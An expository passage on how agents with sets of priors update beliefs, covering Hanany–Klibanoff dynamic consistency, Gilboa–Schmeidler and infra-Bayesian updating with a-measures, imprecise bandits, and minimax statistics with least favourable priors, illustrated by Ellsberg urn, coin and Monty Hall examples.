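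In their example there are three states, and the credal set contains every weighted average of (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The agent can choose any of four acts or their mixtures, and values them all at 4.15. It then learns that the third state has not occurred. If it chose the act (1, 16.75, 1), its updated probability for the first state lies between 0.125 and 0.6. If it chose (8.4, 5.9, 0.9), the range is 0.6 to 7/9. The only posterior common to both ranges gives the first state probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, so a rule that ignores which of the tied acts the agent picked leaves it with a single probability distribution. The evidence alone does not justify that precision, since prior-by-prior updating gives a range from 0.125 to 7/9.

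### Stronger forms of consistency

The consistency axiom requires only that the chosen plan remain at least as good as the feasible alternatives after updating. It doesn't cover other plans or infeasible alternatives, and it allows ties. Hanany and Klibanoff tried strengthening the axiom on each of these three points in turn, and found that no updating rule for maxmin preferences satisfies any of the stronger versions.

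A stronger axiom would require updating to preserve the agent's whole ranking of the feasible acts that match the plan outside E. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent can choose any non-negative payoffs on black and red, as long as four times the black payoff plus three times the red payoff is at most 29. One of its best choices is (5, 3, 1), and keeping to it after learning "not yellow" requires β = 4/7. The agent rejected (4, 3, 1) and (27/4, 0, 1), which were both worth 2.5 in advance. With β = 4/7 they are worth 25/7 and 27/7, so the agent is no longer indifferent between them.

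Another approach would compare the plan with every act that matches it outside E, whether or not the agent could have chosen that act. Suppose the plan, (5, 3, 1), is the only available act. Several unavailable acts, including (31/4, 0, 1), have the same value in advance. For the plan to stay equal in value to the closest of these acts, β must again be 4/7, but then (31/4, 0, 1) is strictly better than the plan.

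The last would prevent a strict preference for the plan from turning into indifference. The plan (2, 1, 1) from the impossibility proof shows why this fails. When black trades for red one for one, the plan is worth 1.333 in advance and (3/2, 3/2, 1) is worth 1.292. Consistency then forces β to be 1/2, which makes both acts worth 3/2 and the agent indifferent.

Hanany and Klibanoff reply that an agent reverses its plan only when it switches from the act it chose to another feasible one. A new ranking of rejected or unavailable acts never leads to such a reversal. This answers the first two failures well, but the third less well. An indifferent agent carries out its plan only because of how it breaks ties, so an unexpected bonus on the alternative, however small, would draw it away. If the agent had expected the bonus, it would have been part of the feasible set, and the rule would have taken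 it into account.

### Other models of ambiguity aversion

The later paper, published in a journal in 2009, extends the approach to nearly all continuous preferences that satisfy uncertainty aversion and never rank an act lower for having better outcomes. Hanany and Klibanoff give a general test for consistency. A rule is consistent exactly when, for every problem, some probability distribution on E meets two conditions. First, the plan's expected utility under that distribution is at least as high as that of every feasible act that matches the plan outside E. Second, every act that the updated agent strictly prefers to the plan has a higher expected utility than the plan under the same distribution. For a maxmin agent, r(· | E) can serve as this distribution.

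The smooth model has no kinks, so an agent that uses it can update consistently without looking at the feasible set. It still has to take its chosen act into account. Write φ for the curve that this agent applies to expected utilities. Hanany and Klibanoff's *smooth rule* gives each prior p a new weight proportional to

old weight × p(E) × φ′(value of g under p) / φ′(value of g under p given E),

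where φ′ is the slope of the curve. The first two factors are Bayes' rule, and the ratio of slopes is the correction for ambiguity aversion. If the curve is a straight line, the ratio is 1 and only Bayes' rule remains.

In the earlier example, the agent puts equal weights on *a* = 1/4 and *a* = 5/12 and has a square-root curve. After "not yellow", Bayes' rule gives the prior with few red balls a weight of 0.438. The smooth rule gives it 0.469 if yellow pays 0 and the agent planned to back black, and 0.406 if yellow pays 1 and the agent planned to back red. These small adjustments are enough to keep the agent to its plan in each case. With the Bayesian weights, it would very slightly prefer black in both.

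The smooth rule is the only consistent one among those that multiply the Bayesian weights by a positive factor that does not depend on the original weights. It gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, and if the curve bends everywhere, a strict preference for the plan stays strict. The two other strengthenings of consistency remain impossible. The payoff on yellow also affects the weights more directly than it does for the maxmin agent, because it enters the value that g has before the evidence arrives. A change in how much Ann values the concert ticket can alter her weights even if she still backs black.

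Updating does not have to depend on goals for *multiplier preferences*, a kind of variational preference introduced by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. An agent with these preferences starts from a reference distribution and penalises other distributions according to how far they diverge from it. Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent can stay consistent by updating the reference distribution with Bayes' rule and leaving the strength of the penalty unchanged. But such an agent satisfies Savage's axioms when choosing among acts like the urn bets, so it cannot make the Ellsberg choices. Hanany and Klibanoff's approach also covers minimax regret with a set of priors, once each payoff is measured as a shortfall from the best feasible payoff in that state.

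For larger problems, the agent needs a systematic way to find the posteriors that support its plan. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, developed algorithms for the maxmin case, which they describe as concise and easy to implement. The agent must also remember what it could have chosen, what it planned, or both, whereas a Bayesian can discard its old options once it has a posterior. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) calls such updating "history dependent".

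Before the evidence arrives, an outside observer can infer the agent's credal set from bets alone. Afterwards, as Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge, the observer, like the agent, must also know the plan and the feasible set to interpret a choice between black and red. They suggest that, psychologically, a consistent rule can be seen as a way of rationalising earlier choices. This invites the objection that the rule's output is not really a belief about the ball.

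## Infra-Bayesian updating, which keeps count of payoffs in unrealised cases

Hanany and Klibanoff's agent keeps to its plan by choosing which posteriors to retain. An agent can also keep to its plan without choosing among posteriors, by continuing to use its original preferences. It then compares bets on black and red as though each still paid the same amount on yellow.

### Giving both acts the same payoff outside the event

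*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) builds a family of updating rules on this idea. To compare two acts after an event E, the agent sets the payoff of both acts outside E to the same value h, then checks which of the resulting acts it preferred before the evidence. With a single prior, the answer is the same for every h. In the urn, however, the agent prefers black if h is 0 and red if h is 1.

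Pires (2002) explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* that Gilboa and Schmeidler place only two conditions on an updating rule. An agent that learns nothing keeps its preferences, and an agent that learns E ranks acts only by what they pay in E. The second condition, consequentialism, means that h must be a fixed part of the rule, so the agent fills in the same h whether a yellow ball would have paid 0 or 1.

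Gilboa and Schmeidler argue for setting h to the best possible prize. An agent that does this treats E as a disappointment, since it assumes it would have received the best outcome if E had not occurred. They think this suits an agent that is already pessimistic enough to judge each act by the prior that is worst for it.

This choice of h leads to maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that gave the evidence its highest probability. To see why, let the best prize have utility 1. Under a prior p, an act f that pays the best prize outside E is worth

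1 − Σ(s in E) p(s) · (1 − u(f(s))).

Each term in the sum is the shortfall from the best prize in one state, weighted by that state's probability. States outside E have no shortfall, so the worst prior tends to be one that makes E likely. In the urn, a bet that pays x on black and y on red is worth 1 − (1 − x)/3 − *a*(1 − y). For all x and y up to 1, this is lowest at *a* = 5/12, the prior with 50 red balls. That prior therefore determines the value of every bet, and it also makes "not yellow" most likely, at 3/4. The agent ranks bets by that prior's posterior, which is 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red.

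Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the two rules coincide for agents whose preferences fit two theories at once, the maxmin rule and a theory of *non-additive probabilities*. A non-additive probability gives each event A a number v(A), but the numbers for an event and its opposite need not sum to 1. For the urn agent, v(A) is the value of a bet that pays 1 on A. It gives red 1/4 and "not red" 7/12. For such agents, Pires notes, the rule also agrees with the one that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer used in their theory of belief functions:

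v(A | E) = [v(A or not E) − v(not E)] / [1 − v(not E)].

For black after "not yellow", this gives (7/12 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 4/9, as before.

With other credal sets, maximum likelihood and filling in the best prize can give different values. Suppose the set contains every mixture of two priors over three states, (0.81, 0.09, 0.10) and (0.08, 0.72, 0.20), and the agent learns that the third state has not occurred. Maximum likelihood keeps only the first prior, which made this evidence more likely, and values a bet on the first state at 0.9. If the agent instead fills in the best prize for the third state, the bet's lowest expected value is 0.28, under the second prior. A sure 0.2 on the two remaining states, filled in the same way, also has a lowest expected value of 0.28, so the agent values the bet at only 0.2.

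Pires prefers to update every prior, arguing that a cautious agent would not reject a prior unless it was sure that the prior was wrong. With a fixed h, the agent also chooses the same colour whatever yellow would have paid, so it can't always keep to its plan. To be consistent, h must be what the plan would have paid. The agent then ranks acts after the evidence as it ranked acts sharing that payoff before the evidence, so the plan that was best beforehand is still best.

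### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a rule of this kind as part of *infra-Bayesianism*, a generalisation of probability theory for agents that learn by acting. They wanted agents to be able to use hypotheses that describe only some features of the environment, because they expected the whole environment to be too complex for an agent to describe.

One example of the updating problem uses a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It does not know which of two environments it is in and has no probability for either.

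- In COPY, the agent gets 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, saying "tails" pays 1 and saying "heads" pays 0.

The agent has four possible plans.

| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
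| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. If the coin lands heads, prior-by-prior updating leaves the agent just as unsure which environment it is in, because both gave heads a probability of 1/2. Saying "heads" gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent is now indifferent between "tails", which fits its best plan, and "heads", which would have halved its guaranteed reward.

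The agent no longer counts the reward it could have expected if the coin had landed tails. Under its plan, tails contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it most needed the reward for heads in REVERSE HEADS.

Kosoy and Appel consider only plans without randomisation, because they don't want to assume that the agent has a source of random numbers that its environment cannot read or bias. With such a source, the agent could guarantee 0.625 by always saying "tails" after seeing tails and saying "heads" a quarter of the time after seeing heads. An agent that updated prior by prior would still choose badly, since after seeing heads it would give each answer half the time.

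### Recording what the other cases were worth

Kosoy and Appel's repair is to store this missing amount next to each probability distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the definition for finite problems. An *a-measure*, short for affine measure, is a pair (m, b). The first part, m, gives each state a non-negative weight, like a probability distribution except that the weights need not sum to 1. The second part, b, is a number called the offset. The a-measure values an act f at

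Σₛ m(s) · u(f(s)) + b,

and the agent judges f by the lowest such value over all its a-measures. Before any evidence arrives, a credal set is simply a set of a-measures whose weights sum to 1 and whose offsets are 0.

When the agent learns E, it changes each a-measure in two ways. It deletes the weights on states outside E, and it adds to b the expected payoff that those states would have contributed:

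new b = old b + Σ(s not in E) m(s) · h(s),

where h(s) is what the agent's plan would have paid in state s.

After the coin lands heads, COPY becomes a weight of 0.5 on heads with an offset of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS becomes a weight of 0.5 on heads with an offset of 0.25. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the flip, so the agent says "tails".

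The offsets depend on the agent's plan, so a different plan can reverse its answer. Suppose the agent had unwisely committed to saying "heads" if the coin landed tails. The offset for COPY would then be 0, while the offset for REVERSE HEADS would still be 0.25. Saying "heads" would have a worst case of 0.25, and saying "tails" would have a worst case of 0. The update keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the rest of its plan, but it doesn't correct a bad plan.

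The agent needs both parts of the a-measure. Suppose one prior gave the evidence a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. If the agent rescales both to 1, it ignores that the first prior predicted the evidence fifty times better. If it leaves them unscaled but has no offsets, every act has a value near zero under the second prior, so the prior that predicted the evidence worst will usually determine an act's value. The offset corrects this by adding back the payoff the agent expected under the second prior in the 99% of cases where the evidence does not occur.

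### The updating formula

The same rule has a form that needs no a-measures, only the agent's values before the evidence. Put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and write V(f, h) for the maxmin value of an act that pays f on E and h outside it. The updated value of f is

V(f | E, h) = [V(f, h) − V(0, h)] / [V(1, h) − V(0, h)].

Infra-Bayesian papers usually write g for the off-event payoff called h here. Subtracting V(0, h) makes the worst possible outcome on E worth 0, and dividing by the denominator then makes the best one worth 1. Neither step changes how acts rank, so the agent orders them by V(f, h), as Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed.

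With a single prior, the off-event payoff cancels from both the numerator and the denominator, and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this in their software by giving an infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure and running it alongside a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses. The two agents' results were identical in four test environments.

In the urn, h is the payoff on yellow. When it is 0:

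- V(0, h) = 0 and V(1, h) = 7/12, the lowest probability of "not yellow".
- Black gets (1/3)/(7/12) = 4/7.
- Red gets (1/4)/(7/12) = 3/7.

When it is 1:

- V(0, h) = 1/4 and V(1, h) = 1, which makes the denominator 3/4, the highest probability of "not yellow".
- Black gets (7/12 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 4/9.
- Red gets (2/3 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 5/9.

In general, black gets 4/(7 + 2h) and red gets (3 + 2h)/(7 + 2h).

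| Payoff on yellow | Denominator | Updated value of black | Updated value of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.583 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3/4 | 0.708 | 0.471 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.444 | 0.556 |

The preferred colour changes at 1/2, the same point at which the best plan changes. In the first row, the agent ranks all bets as a Bayesian would using only the prior for the urn with 30 red balls, and in the last row it does the same with the prior for the urn with 50.

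The denominator replaces the probability of the evidence. It measures how much the agent's payoff on E can change its worst case, given what it would have received otherwise. If the denominator is zero, nothing the agent can do on E affects its worst case, and the update is undefined, as Bayes' rule is for an event of probability zero. When h is 0, this happens if any prior in the credal set gives E probability zero, but when h is 1, it happens only if every prior does.

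Kosoy and Appel also let an agent hold ordinary probabilities over several hypotheses, each with its own credal set. They proved an analogue of Bayes' theorem in which the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by that hypothesis's denominator and then rescales. Goals can therefore affect which hypothesis the agent favours after updating. Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities on two hypotheses about the urn. The first is the usual credal set, and the second is that the urn holds exactly 40 balls of each colour, which gives "not yellow" a probability of 2/3. When the agent learns "not yellow", the probability of the first hypothesis falls to 7/15 if yellow would have paid 0 and rises to 9/17 if yellow would have paid 1.

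### Why the result may not be a credal set

When yellow pays 1/2, the agent doesn't behave as if it had a single posterior with even odds, even though black and red both get 1/2 in the table. A sure payoff of 1/2 on both colours has an updated value of 9/16, but it would be worth exactly 1/2 under any set of probability distributions.

The difference comes from the a-measures. After the update and rescaling, the prior with 30 red balls has weights of 1/2 on black and 3/8 on red, with an offset of 1/8. The prior with 50 red balls has weights of 1/2 on black and 5/8 on red, with no offset. The weights sum to 7/8 and 9/8 respectively, so neither set is a probability distribution. The agent can't rescale each set separately to sum to 1, because that would change which prior is worse for a given act.

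Halving the stakes has a similar effect. The agent is indifferent between 1 on black and 1 on red, but it values 1/2 on red at 5/16 and 1/2 on black at 1/4. The smaller bet on red pays the same as the plan would have paid on yellow, so the two payoffs together fully hedge against the unknown split of the 80 balls, while the larger bet on red is only partly hedged. The agent therefore violates certainty-independence, the axiom that mixing two acts with the same constant act preserves their ranking.

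Hanany and Klibanoff's result that a consistent update rule must depend on the feasible set covers only agents that still follow the maxmin rule after the update. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this result by keeping count of payoffs in unrealised cases. An agent that still follows the maxmin rule loses the kink in its preferences at the plan (2, 1, 1). An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the kink because it still compares its payoff on red with the 1 it would have received on yellow. It can therefore follow that plan in both of Hanany and Klibanoff's problems with one updated ranking.

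For the same reason, the rule satisfies all three stronger forms of consistency that no rule in Hanany and Klibanoff's class can satisfy. It preserves every strict preference and every tie among acts that pay h outside E, whether or not those acts were available.

In exchange, the updated values depend more directly on the agent's goals. If Ann lost all interest in the concert ticket, her updated value for black under the infra-Bayesian rule would rise from 8/15 to 4/7, although she would bet on black either way. Her posteriors under Hanany and Klibanoff's largest rule would not change.

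Kosoy has said that the correct updating rule was already in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 work and that the results are equivalent, although that work expressed beliefs as rankings of acts rather than as a-measures. The formula supports this if h can vary with the plan. Gilboa and Schmeidler held h fixed, and their preferred choice of h keeps consequentialism but gives up consistency. Kosoy sees the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as combining sets of priors with reinforcement learning theory, in which an agent learns from the rewards and observations that follow its actions.

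### Current notation

Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents the theory in terms of losses, so the agent minimises its highest expected loss. Gelb calls a credal set "crisp", because a distribution is either in it or not. The fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, moves to fuzzy sets, to which a distribution can belong to a degree between 0 and 1.

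A *contribution* is a list of non-negative weights that sum to at most 1. A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the all-zero one and, for each contribution in it, every smaller one. A distribution's degree of membership in the set is the largest factor by which it can be multiplied and still be in the set.

In the urn example, suppose yellow would have brought the best outcome, and so no loss. The agent can then delete yellow from each prior without recording an offset. The prior with 30 red balls leaves a contribution of 1/3 on black and 1/4 on red, and the one with 50 leaves 1/3 and 5/12. In the resulting supracontribution, the first prior's posterior, (4/7, 3/7), belongs to degree 7/12, and the second's, (4/9, 5/9), belongs to degree 3/4. These degrees are the probabilities that the two priors gave to "not yellow", so the agent keeps both posteriors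 but counts each only as far as its prior predicted the evidence.

Gelb uses the missing weight for a different purpose, in problems where someone has predicted the agent's policy. If the agent acts against the prediction built into a hypothesis, that branch loses its weight, and Gelb interprets the lost weight as the probability of a logical contradiction. In counterfactual mugging, one of these problems, an agent that has lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay for the sake of the case where it would have won.

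### Learning with credal sets

In recent papers, Kosoy, Appel and others ask whether an agent can learn which credal set describes its environment. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) begins with a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees an outcome. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of outcomes. Kosoy replaces this distribution with a fixed but unknown credal set, from which an adversary can choose any distribution in each round.

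The learner's benchmark is the maxmin value of the true hypothesis, which is the best average reward an agent could guarantee if it knew every arm's credal set. *Regret* is how far the learner's total reward over T rounds falls short of T times this value. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to a wide class of problems in which the environment can also react to the learner's past behaviour. They don't measure regret against the best action in hindsight, the more common standard, because for some of these problems that regret must grow exponentially with episode length. For reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, they reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to roughly √T, where T is the number of episodes. Their algorithm is not computationally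 efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case that a learner can solve in polynomial time, again with regret of roughly √T. In this case, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the chosen arm to the average outcome. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner exists for them unless P = NP.

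A simpler version of their algorithm, with regret of roughly T^(2/3), works in blocks. In each block, the learner picks the arm with the best worst-case reward under its current guess about the equations, plays it many times and averages the outcomes. If the average doesn't fit the guess, the learner widens the guess to include it. The rewards affect which arm the learner tries, but not how it revises its guess after seeing the outcomes.

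This learner does not use offsets. Under any one hypothesis, the adversary chooses again from the same credal sets in every round, so the hypothesis is rectangular across rounds. The payoffs the learner would have received in other cases therefore do not affect which distribution is worst for it next.

Aryal and colleagues implemented the infra-Bayesian update in what they describe as the first working agent of its kind. In one test, the chance of a reward varies between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second, by a mechanism unknown to the agent. The agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also lead it to the second arm.

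In another test, one arm pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also carries some chance of a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents have probabilities for which arm is better and for whether the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has them only for which arm is better. The table gives results for agents that always choose the arm that looks best to them.

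| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gives it about a hundred times the median regret of the well-informed Bayesian. The tests compare it only with agents that average over their uncertainty, not with a maxmin agent that updates prior by prior, so they show the effects of worst-case evaluation but not how much the offset adds.

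## Minimax statistics and the prior that is worst for a given loss function

Statisticians who plan for the worst case meet the same dependence on goals. It is easier to see in their work because they write the goal down as a *loss function*, which measures how bad each action is in each state. In Abraham Wald's 1950 framework, a statistician chooses a *decision rule*, which specifies an action for every possible set of data. The rule's expected loss in a state is its average loss over the data that the state could produce. The *minimax* rule is the one whose highest expected loss across all the states is as low as possible.

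*Gamma-minimax* is a less cautious version of minimax for a statistician who can rule out some priors. It minimizes the highest expected loss over a set of priors, usually written Γ. It is the same as Wald's rule if Γ contains every prior, and the same as ordinary Bayesian decision-making if Γ contains only one. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so the urn agent that plans by maxmin expected utility uses Gamma-minimax with its credal set as Γ.

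### A game against Nature

To find a minimax rule, statisticians often treat the problem as a game. The statistician picks a rule, and an imaginary opponent called Nature picks a prior and gains whatever the statistician loses. If the game has an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Nature's choice is then a *least favourable prior*, one that makes the statistician's best achievable expected payoff as low as possible. The statistician's choice is a minimax rule. It is also a best reply to Nature's prior, so a Bayesian who held that prior could choose the same rule.

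This also works for minimax regret. Nature's gain in state θ is c(θ) − U(δ, θ), where U(δ, θ) is the expected payoff of the rule δ. For minimax loss, c(θ) is zero, and for minimax regret it is the best expected payoff available to someone who knows θ. The statistician can't affect c(θ), so under both criteria the best reply to a given prior is the rule with the highest expected payoff. But c(θ) affects which prior Nature picks.

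Lim and Park prove that the action the minimax rule prescribes after the data arrive is optimal under the posterior that Bayes' rule derives from the least favourable prior, except perhaps after data to which that prior gave probability zero. Under the prior, a rule's expected payoff is the average, over the possible data, of its action's expected payoff under each posterior. If another action did better after data with positive probability, the statistician could switch to it for those data alone and raise the average, so the minimax rule would not have been the best reply to the prior.

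The same argument shows that a Bayesian keeps to a plan. But a Bayesian uses the same prior for every decision, while here the prior is a result of the calculation. It depends on the criterion and on which rules are available, and it may not be unique.

### The urn's least favourable priors

In the urn, Nature picks *a*, the probability of red, between 1/4 and 5/12. If yellow pays y, an agent that knew *a* would back the likelier of black and red after "not yellow", and could expect

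max(1/3, *a*) + y(2/3 − *a*).

The least favourable priors are those that make this value as small as possible. When y = 0, the value is 1/3 for every *a* up to 1/3 and rises after that, so the least favourable priors have *a* between 1/4 and 1/3. When y = 1, the value is the larger of 1 − *a* and 2/3, which is lowest when *a* is between 1/3 and 5/12. Updating these two ranges by Bayes' rule gives the same goal-dependent posteriors that Hanany and Klibanoff's largest rule keeps.

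| Payoff on yellow | Criterion | Hedge on offer | Least favourable *a* | Updated probability of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Payoff | No | 1/4 to 1/3 | 1/2 to 4/7 |
| 1 | Payoff | No | 1/3 to 5/12 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
| 0 | Payoff | Yes | 1/4 to 17/57 | 19/36 to 4/7 |
| 0 | Regret | No | 1/3 to 5/12 | 4/9 to 1/2 |

The third row adds the earlier hedge, which pays 19/36 on black or red, and this narrows the range of priors. The last row changes the criterion to expected regret, which is *a* for backing black and 1/3 for backing red, whatever yellow pays. Nature chooses *a* to make the smaller of the two as large as possible, and any *a* of at least 1/3 does this.

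If yellow pays strictly between 0 and 1, the only least favourable prior has *a* = 1/3. The agent then considers black and red equally likely after "not yellow" and is indifferent between betting on them. This posterior is compatible with the best plan, but the agent couldn't work out the plan from it. When yellow pays 1/4, for example, the best plan is to bet on black with probability 3/4, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.417. Always betting on black is just as good under the posterior but guarantees only 0.396.

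### Two ways to score a forecast

A forecast can depend on the loss function even when the forecaster's only task is to state probabilities. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of four doors, with probability 1/3 each for doors 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for doors 3 and 4. The host knows where the car is and opens either door 1 or doors 3 and 4 together, never revealing the car. If the car is behind door 2, the host can do either, and the contestant does not know how the host chooses.

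The contestant then states a probability for each closed door. *Logarithmic loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct door, and *Brier loss* is the sum of the squared errors over all the doors. Both are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster with a single probability distribution does best by stating it. A Bayesian would therefore give the same answer under either loss, but a contestant who guards against the worst host gives different answers.

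| What the host opens | Probability of door 2, logarithmic loss | Probability of door 2, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doors 3 and 4 | 0.333 | 0.378 |
| Door 1 | 0.333 | 0.282 |

The difference comes from what the host does when the car is behind door 2. The host who is hardest to predict makes each of the two moves half the time under logarithmic loss, but opens doors 3 and 4 about 61% of the time under Brier loss.

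Worst-case updating does not always depend on the loss. In the usual three-door game, the contestant's first choice has probability 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3 under both losses. Van Ommen and colleagues find a condition for the worst host that does not involve the loss function. Each door must have the same probability after every message that leaves it possible, as door 2 does in the logarithmic column. This condition identifies the worst host for logarithmic loss with any set of messages, and for every suitably symmetric loss in a class of games that includes Monty Hall. They suggest that in those cases a cautious person can treat the updated probabilities as what the evidence gives reason to believe. Their four-door game shows that this does not extend to every problem.

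### Testing a rule once the data are in

Lim and Park use the updated least favourable prior to test whether a minimax rule is still credible after the data arrive. If the rule's action makes sense only under beliefs that the data have made implausible, the statistician has good reason to abandon the rule.

One of their examples is a choice between an old treatment and a new one, using data on 1,100 people. A fair coin toss determines which treatment each person gets, and the treatment either succeeds or fails. The econometrician Jörg Stoye derived the minimax-regret rule for this problem in 2009. Under this rule, the decision maker adds the successes on the new treatment to the failures on the old one, and adopts the new treatment if the total is more than half the sample.

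Suppose that 1,000 people got the old treatment and 550 of them succeeded, while 100 got the new one and 99 succeeded. The old treatment's failures plus the new treatment's successes come to 450 + 99 = 549, one short of half the 1,100 people. The rule therefore keeps the old treatment, even though it worked 55% of the time and the new one worked 99% of the time.

Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior in this problem puts all its probability on a single size of the difference between the two success rates. With 1,100 people, that size is about 0.023. A larger difference would increase the loss from a wrong choice but make the error less likely, and the product of the loss and the chance of error is highest at 0.023. At this difference, the rule picks the worse treatment about 23% of the time. Since the prior gives every other size a probability of zero, no data can move the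 posterior away from 0.023, not even the observed difference of 0.44, which has a standard error of about 0.019.

A fair coin would almost never split 1,100 people so unevenly, so a statistician could depart from the rule after seeing such a split and leave its worst-case guarantee almost unchanged. The example shows that the guarantee places little constraint on how the rule treats very unlikely data.

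Lim and Park also found milder cases in a real experiment with 500 Saudi men. Researchers told half of them how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 uninformed men. A one-sided test favours giving the information (p = 0.041), but someone following the minimax-regret rule would withhold it. Lim and Park list 18 such subgroups, which they found by searching many overlapping ones, and only two of the 18 pass the test at the 5% level.

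They caution that the updated least favourable prior is a belief that would justify the action, and need not be what the decision-maker actually believes. The test is whether anyone could reasonably hold it. The prior's dependence on sample size supports this caution. With 110 people instead of 1,100, the least favourable difference would be about 0.07, yet nobody's opinion of a treatment should depend on how many people are about to try it. In the Gamma-minimax case, Lim and Park take the agent's beliefs after the data to be the whole set of posteriors from prior-by-prior updating.

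That option is of little use to a statistician who started with every possible prior. If the data have positive probability in every state, updating the set of all priors returns the same set, so the statistician learns nothing.

### Whether Nature chooses before or after the data

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain the conflict between plans and later choices using two games. In the first, a bookie picks a distribution from the agent's set before the agent observes anything. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing the agent's observation.

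In their example, the agent has to predict whether Y is 0 or 1, and loses 1 if it is wrong. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. It will first observe another quantity, X, but it knows nothing about how X and Y are related.

- If the bookie moves first, the agent should ignore X and always predict 1. Its expected loss is 1/3 however X and Y are related.
- If the bookie moves second, then whatever X turns out to be, the bookie can give Y = 1 any probability from 0 to 1. The agent's best choice is to toss a fair coin, with an expected loss of 1/2.

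The observation makes the agent worse off in the second game because the bookie can use it too. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, an earlier paper by Grünwald and Halpern, gives two conditions that make it sensible to ignore the observation in the first game. The set must contain every distribution that fits the known probabilities of Y, and the loss must not depend on X.

In both games, the strategy that is best before the observation is still best afterwards. An agent changes its mind only if it plans for the first game and then acts as if it were playing the second. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency, as long as the agent is clear about which game it is playing.

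The two games also show why the payoff on yellow matters. In the first, Nature must commit to one urn, so when yellow pays 1, the hedge between red and yellow still protects the agent. In the second, Nature chooses the urn after the agent hears "not yellow", so the hedge no longer protects the agent. Prior-by-prior updating is right for the second game. For the first, Grünwald and Halpern show that when the set of distributions is convex, the minimax rule amounts to updating a single distribution from the set, and the loss function determines which one.

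Someone filled the urn before the draw, which suggests the first game. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, make a similar argument about data of unknown quality. The quality of a source is uncertain but stable, so Nature shouldn't be able to change it to suit each sample. If it could, a larger sample would not reduce the agent's worst-case regret. But Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most agents face no bookie. These agents know only that the true distribution is somewhere in the set, and use the game to decide what to guard against. For them, the order of moves is a choice about how to be cautious that the set of priors does not determine.

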